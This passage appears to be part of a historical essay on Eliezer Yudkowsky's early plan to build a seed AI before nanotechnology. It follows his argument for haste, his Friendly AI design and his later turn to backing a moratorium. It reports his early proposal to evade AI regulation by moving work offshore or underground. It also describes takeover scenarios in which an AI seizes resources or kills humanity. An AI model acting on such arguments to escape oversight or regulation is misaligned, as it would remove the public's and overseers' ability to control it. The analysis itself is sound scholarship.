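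Yudkowsky was probably right that the choice can't be put off forever. Delay could still be useful, because people who face the choice later may know more about how to make it. He had particular reason to accept this, given how much he thought he still had to learn.

The daily deaths are a real reason not to wait, but they can be weighed against the possible benefit of delay. At 150,000 a day, about 55 million people die each year, a little under 1% of the six billion then alive. Suppose a successful Singularity would end all death and a failed one would kill everyone. Then, even counting only people already living, a year's delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it raised the chance of success by about one percentage point. The argument from daily deaths also fits badly with Yudkowsky's earlier remark to Bostrom that, within a thousand years or so, the date did not matter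 morally.

### Why he would not hold nanotechnology back

Slowing nanotechnology could also let the Singularity arrive first. Den Otter told Yudkowsky that his refusal to act against nanotechnology made no sense unless he needed it to build his AI. Yudkowsky defended the refusal in the *Principles* under the name "Nonsuppression", on four grounds.

- **Pragmatic.** If the Western democracies banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. He compared this to refusing to build the atomic bomb in the Second World War, which could have handed victory to Hitler. He supported efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, but thought that suppressing their development was suicide.
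- **The Prisoner's Dilemma**, a situation in which two parties each gain by acting against the other but do worse if both do so. Some people thought nanotechnology would save the world and AI would end it. If they and the Singularitarians sabotaged each other, less far-sighted organisations would end up in charge of both.
- **The spread of fear.** A campaign for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would produce a law against every advanced technology, including AI.
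- **Ethical.** Human beings cannot trust themselves to know which technologies to suppress. For all he knew, AI hardware might depend on research in nanotechnology.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, agreed with much of Yudkowsky's diagnosis but reached the opposite conclusion in an essay in Wired in April 2000. He thought machines able to assemble things from molecules were quite likely within twenty years, and that destructive uses would be far easier to create than constructive ones. He also saw AI as a danger, because intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and might replace humanity. A news report published by IATP, an American policy institute, quoted him as saying that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", which meant limiting both the dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision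 to give up biological weapons as a precedent, and wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

Joy did not persuade the Extropians. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, one of the founders of their magazine called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic. Yudkowsky wrote in February 2001 that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but that his remedies were unworkable and came from "future panic".

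Joy's precedent gives some support to both sides. The United States gave up its biological weapons, and most countries signed a treaty against them. The Soviet Union also signed it but then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which is what one would expect from Yudkowsky's pragmatic argument.

But even a temporary, imperfect ban could have been enough. On Yudkowsky's own dates, slowing nanotechnology by ten years would have closed the gap as well as speeding up AI by ten years, and would have left more time to work on AI carefully. The forum essay *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a later version of the race argument, in which superintelligence would help people build defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. That is a reason to want AI first, but it supports slowing nanotechnology as much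 as hurrying AI. So the case for haste depends heavily on the claim that slowing nanotechnology would simply let worse people develop it first. The claim may be true, but Yudkowsky did not estimate how far behind those people were.

### The project

The *Plan* was meant to make up the ten years. Yudkowsky thought that no single team could write a mind in time, so he wanted AI to grow as the Web had, with a small group supplying the core and everyone else building on it. The core, an open-source architecture called Aicore, would first be used to help programmers write and debug software. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies would have good reason to adopt anything that made software cheaper. An AI industry would grow around Aicore, and the project would put the industry's improvements into a seed AI running on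 rented supercomputers.

A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first steps. Yudkowsky estimated that it needed about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. This would support one developer working on a new programming language and Yudkowsky working on Aicore. Later he hoped for a couple of dozen staff and for donations from Silicon Valley millionaires. (After the institute opened in July 2000, he dropped the open-source industry in favour of a private research team.)

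His main evidence that this could work was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at game-playing and chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt to build a mind, and found this "oddly comforting" because it meant there was no long history of failure. But it also meant he had almost no record from which to estimate how long the job would take. He described the first version of Aicore as "simply an idea" that needed at least another month of thought before it became a design.

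He expected opposition from the public and from governments. He thought the project should resist regulation of AI and, if that failed, evade it by keeping copies of its work offshore and being ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a government banned AI completely, the programmers might have to go underground and submit their code anonymously in encrypted form. He had already abandoned a plan to run the final AI across the Internet because it made too tempting a target for regulators. These positions follow from his premise that humanity would die unless AI came before nanotechnology, which made a law delaying AI as dangerous as nanotechnological weapons.

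The *Plan* also covers what to do if nanotechnology came first. People could try to get survival stations into space before the war. Yudkowsky thought the best chance was to design a seed AI in advance that would make up for its lack of intelligence with the huge computing power of nanotechnological computers. In March 2000 he told a list member who hoped to prevent a nanowar that this was hopeless in the long run, and that the aim should be to delay the war for a couple of years after such computers appeared. He wanted the computers to go to four people, including himself. He needed at least 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, and probably 10<sup>21</sup> to succeed by brute force.

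### How the forecast turned out

Neither technology arrived on time. The *Plan*'s target year was 2010. In July of that year, Vinge (2010) reported in *The Technological Singularity* that friends were asking him whether the Singularity was on schedule. He kept to his 1993 range of 2005 to 2030.

Yudkowsky was badly wrong about when nanotechnology would arrive. He had given a 95% chance that the programmable assemblers Drexler described would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and then moved his estimate earlier. As of late 2026, nobody has built them. If progress slowed, his mistake was to assume, as CRNS dates do, that its pace would stay constant. Joy's twenty years have also passed, so the error was not limited to people who wanted a Singularity. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "overjoyed" to have until 2020 to create a seed AI, and nanotechnology had not arrived by then.

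AI is now much more advanced, and people who expect superintelligence soon discuss how to postpone it. In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 as a successor to the widely read *AI 2027*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years, the same amount of time Yudkowsky had wanted to save.

Yudkowsky's later warnings still include molecular nanotechnology, but in them AI arrives first. The forum essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* investigates how far research on such machines has got. It starts from one of his scenarios, in which a hostile AI invents the technology and uses it to kill everyone.

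## How Yudkowsky came to reject the case for haste

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in July 2000, with Brian Atkins as its first funder, to build the seed AI that Yudkowsky wanted before nanotechnology arrived. That year he began to doubt that a smarter mind would automatically do good. He still kept hurrying until about the end of 2002, and he remained sceptical of government restrictions on AI for years afterward. He never stopped believing that a self-improving AI could quickly become enormously powerful.

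### A small hole in the argument

In a note at the head of the revised *Plan*, Yudkowsky declared much of it obsolete since the institute's founding. He now thought he understood seed AI well enough that a private team might write one with fewer resources, so he no longer needed an open-source industry. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a September 2008 essay, he recalled dropping the open-source project as one of the few changes he made after admitting that AI could be dangerous. Concern about the danger may have contributed to the decision, but the reason he gave at the time was that AI looked easier.

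The idea of Friendly AI came from a gap in Yudkowsky's wager, which had set aside the possibility that nothing matters. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled noticing in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. By his own logic he could ignore that preference, since nothing would be right or wrong if life was meaningless. But those people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes, and he hated the thought of people fighting over the Singularity. He also thought of Atkins, who was paying for the work and would probably rather not die in a meaningless universe. So he started designing a fallback morality, thinking he was fixing a minor flaw.

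The April 2001 revision of the *Principles* supports this account. Yudkowsky still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, but if there were no ultimate good, he would choose endless growth for every human being. He still wrote that humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible".

Damien Sullivan had already raised the objection in 1996. In 2000 Yudkowsky finally had a motive to work on the problem instead of arguing it away.

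### Designing benevolence

The result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a text of nearly book length published in June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term "Friendly AI" to any AI that makes plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, no matter how far it develops beyond human ability. He defined unfriendly AI as "An AI that starts killing people."

Most proposals Yudkowsky had heard involved unbreakable rules to restrain what an AI really wanted. He argued that selfishness and resentment, which evolution took millions of years to build into people, were too complicated to appear in a program unless someone put them there. He concluded that designers had no hostile nature to restrain and should make the AI want to be benevolent. He thought rules imposed against its will would fail anyway once it was smart enough.

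Because programmers might describe benevolence wrongly, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat their description as possibly mistaken evidence about what they were trying to describe, much as a student treats a textbook, rather than as a definition. An AI built this way would have a reason to accept corrections, or to slow its own growth when asked. As it matured, it would look past the programmers' opinions to the mental processes that lead people in general to their moral views. He was aiming for a mind at least as philosophically sophisticated as any human who had ever lived, and gave Martin Luther King as his example.

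This brought him close to Bostrom's 1998 position that designers must make an AI care about people. It also undermined the older hope that an AI would become kind on its own, because if complicated motives do not appear by themselves, kindness will not either.

### Why he still opposed slowing down

Yudkowsky now counted badly designed AI among the things that could wipe out humanity. In his chapter on policy, he still rejected both regulation and relinquishment. He also argued for speed on the grounds that better computers reduce the ingenuity needed to build an AI, but not the ingenuity needed to make it friendly. Eventually a lone hacker could build one, or it could even happen by accident. When hardware is scarce, anyone clever enough to build an AI is probably clever enough to make it safe, but this is no longer true once hardware is abundant. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive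 soon after computers became powerful enough to run any AI.

Yudkowsky estimated that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as many hours of programming as the rest of the work, so a careful project would not fall far behind a careless one.

Bill Joy had written that "we" must relinquish dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that humanity was not united enough to be called "we". If it could decide not to develop AI, it could more easily decide to end world hunger. He argued that a ban would leave AI to states that ignored it, then to smaller groups and finally to individuals. He expected legislators who regulated AI to choose rules that sounded absolute, like Asimov's laws. He also did not believe that any law could both guarantee a friendly AI and let a court check whether programmers had obeyed it.

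He also thought that people who find every risk of extinction unacceptable choose badly between risks. They may reject a 20% risk in favor of a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk, even though the second option carries an 85.5% chance of disaster overall.

The argument from computing power omits what people can learn during a delay. A problem takes less ingenuity to solve as others publish parts of the solution, and in 2001 the theory of Friendly AI consisted largely of Yudkowsky's own first attempt. If safety research could advance faster than hardware spread, building AI more slowly would have helped.

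### The mistake he found

Yudkowsky wrote the 2008 essays mostly from memory because he found his old work too painful to reread, so the earlier texts are an important check on them.

*Raised in Technophilia* is about how he came to fear nanotechnology. He had grown up seeing scientists and engineers as the good side and people who worried about technology as the bad side. He dated his first doubts to 1997 or 1998, when the debate about defences against nanotechnology made him realise that humanity might die out. He then decided that AI had to come first, which he had already been planning, "but now, with a different reason".

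The Extropians archive supports his account. In November 1996 he told the list to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, and by September 1997 he was arguing about nanotechnological war. The deadline could still have been a good reason for haste, but it was not his original one.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he returned to the wager. He had assumed, without noticing, that when people call something "right", they mean that an argument for it could move any mind whatever. He had also treated value as a kind of substance that a meaningless universe would lack. But decisions depend only on differences in value between outcomes. People's choices matter no more if every outcome is worth 100 than if every outcome is worth 0, so the zero in his calculation had nothing to do with whether life had a meaning.

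Yudkowsky thought his main mistake had been trying to plan around something he did not understand. He had judged morality too hard for humans and linked it to the mysteries of consciousness and of why anything exists. He had guessed that the answer lay in unknown physics, and left all of these questions to a superintelligence. He had thought the urgency justified working from his best guess. By 2008 he held that nobody should build a superintelligence on a provisional understanding, however many lives seemed to depend on speed.

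Yudkowsky wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he finally saw the mistake while working on a science-fiction story. He had been thinking of intelligence and natural selection as opposites, but the story needed a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought or evolution. He noticed that all three steer the future into a small set of possible outcomes, and called anything that does this an "optimization process". He now saw intelligence as the ability to reach a goal, separate from the goal itself, which could be anything. This is close to what Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis.

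He then asked what his 1997 design would have done, and concluded that it would have pointlessly wiped out humanity. It would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This probably follows from the "interim" goal. A machine that hasn't yet discovered its real purpose has reason to collect whatever would be useful for almost any purpose, and it would keep collecting if it never found one through logic.

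### "I'm not ready"

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dated this realisation to late 2002. He decided he had to stop and say that he was not ready to write code, because he did not know how to build such a mind safely. This was hard to admit in a field that gave credit to people who had code, or at least plans to write some. He had accepted for years that humanity might die out, but had never really believed that the Singularity itself could fail. He now saw that his careful arguments for taking the risk would not have made the machine any less deadly.

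He blamed the delay partly on having adopted Friendly AI as a contingency plan. This let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, without any single shock large enough to make him rethink his strategy. His texts from 2001 fit this description well, since he had added a theory of benevolence but still wanted to go as fast as before.

The date is less certain, and Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. One reader remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier, and being intensely relieved when the work on Friendly AI came out, though that was before Yudkowsky decided to stop. Another quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but that it would need at least $100 million a year. He wrote that humanity was not paying enough attention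 to support such projects, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". Either he had not yet had his realisation, or he still felt pressed by a deadline after it.

He still wanted to build a superintelligence eventually. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", which the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes as designing AIs to pursue what people would want under ideal conditions of knowledge and morality. The proposal keeps his earlier view that wiser minds would choose better than we do, but those minds are now idealised versions of our own.

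### Losing the race

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on the essay that stopping to solve safety was itself risky. He expected Friendly AI to take longer to develop than the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably be overtaken by others and have little influence on the future. He also doubted that anyone could solve it without a concrete AI design to work on.

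Yudkowsky replied that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI", meaning that safety rules out most designs from the start. He had abandoned his 2001 estimate that safety would add little to the work. But if safety shapes the whole design, a careful project is even more likely to finish late. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered Legg more directly by pointing out that being first to a bad outcome is no use. Carl Shulman accepted that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival could sometimes make sense, but warned that people are biased in applying this reasoning.

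Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a careful project has a 10% chance of finishing first and would then have a 50% chance of producing a good AI, while its rivals would have a 5% chance. The overall chance of a good result is

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 9.5%

If hurrying raises the project's chance of finishing first to 40%, and a hurried project produces a good AI with probability *s*, the overall chance becomes

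0.40 × *s* + 0.60 × 0.05

This is better than 9.5% only if *s* is above about 16%. Yudkowsky thought that for people who did not understand the problem, *s* was close to zero, so he had no reason to hurry. But the careful project rarely saves the world either. To do much better than 9.5%, someone would have to change what the rivals do.

### From stopping himself to stopping everyone

In 2008, Yudkowsky still thought his old warnings about regulation were more or less correct, although he had come to sympathize more with people who feared technology and had lost much of his faith in science and private industry.

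In a 2023 essay in Time magazine, he called on governments to impose an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the renamed Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They want an international agreement to prevent that.

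Yudkowsky's later reasons reverse his early argument about morality. In 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan quoted a list of Yudkowsky's premises. The first includes the claim that "AIs are not automatically nice", and the second is that an AI could kill people for their atoms without hating them. Yudkowsky had already accepted the second premise in the 1990s, but he thought then that the AI might be right to kill them.

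He now supports something very like the relinquishment he had called impossible in 2001. He had expected ordinary computers to bring AI within everyone's reach, but the most advanced systems have come from large data centres full of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and inspectors could count them, which would make a ban easier to enforce. His old objection still applies to a long ban, because better methods let people do the same work with fewer chips. In the Time essay he proposed lowering the permitted amount of computing power as methods improved, which might keep a ban working for longer but would restrict more and more ordinary computing.

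### What readers make of the early texts

Some readers admire Yudkowsky for changing his mind. The researcher Stuart Armstrong called the account of Yudkowsky's folly a useful and sobering reminder, and the institute's strategy update of January 2024 links to it. Yudkowsky had built his reputation and an institute on the earlier view, and he described his mistakes in more detail than most critics would have. This is good evidence that he can give up a belief he is attached to, but weaker evidence that he does so quickly, since Sullivan and Bostrom had given him the main objections by 1998.

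Another reader, Cormac, asked Yudkowsky in 2008 how much these failures had reduced his confidence in his current thinking, and said he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure. Ben Garfinkel developed the point in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He used Yudkowsky's record, including the forecast that nanotechnology would soon cause extinction, to argue that people give Yudkowsky's warnings about AI too much weight. After a long discussion, Garfinkel wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

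Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made that forecast, and he has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That is a fair answer to criticism of his old moral theory, which he has refuted himself, but a weaker answer to criticism of his forecasts. In the 2008 essays he presented the danger from nanotechnology as something he had been right to notice, and he did not take back the date of 2010, then two years away. The early forecast also resembles his present one, since in both a new technology kills everyone unless people take drastic action first. That gives readers a reason to check his current arguments for themselves, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

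People who want AI built quickly can also still use the early texts, because Yudkowsky's change of mind does not make the arguments in them false. The 150,000 deaths a day were real, and he still defended much of what he had written about the drawbacks of regulation. But those arguments favour haste only if the AI is likely to turn out well.
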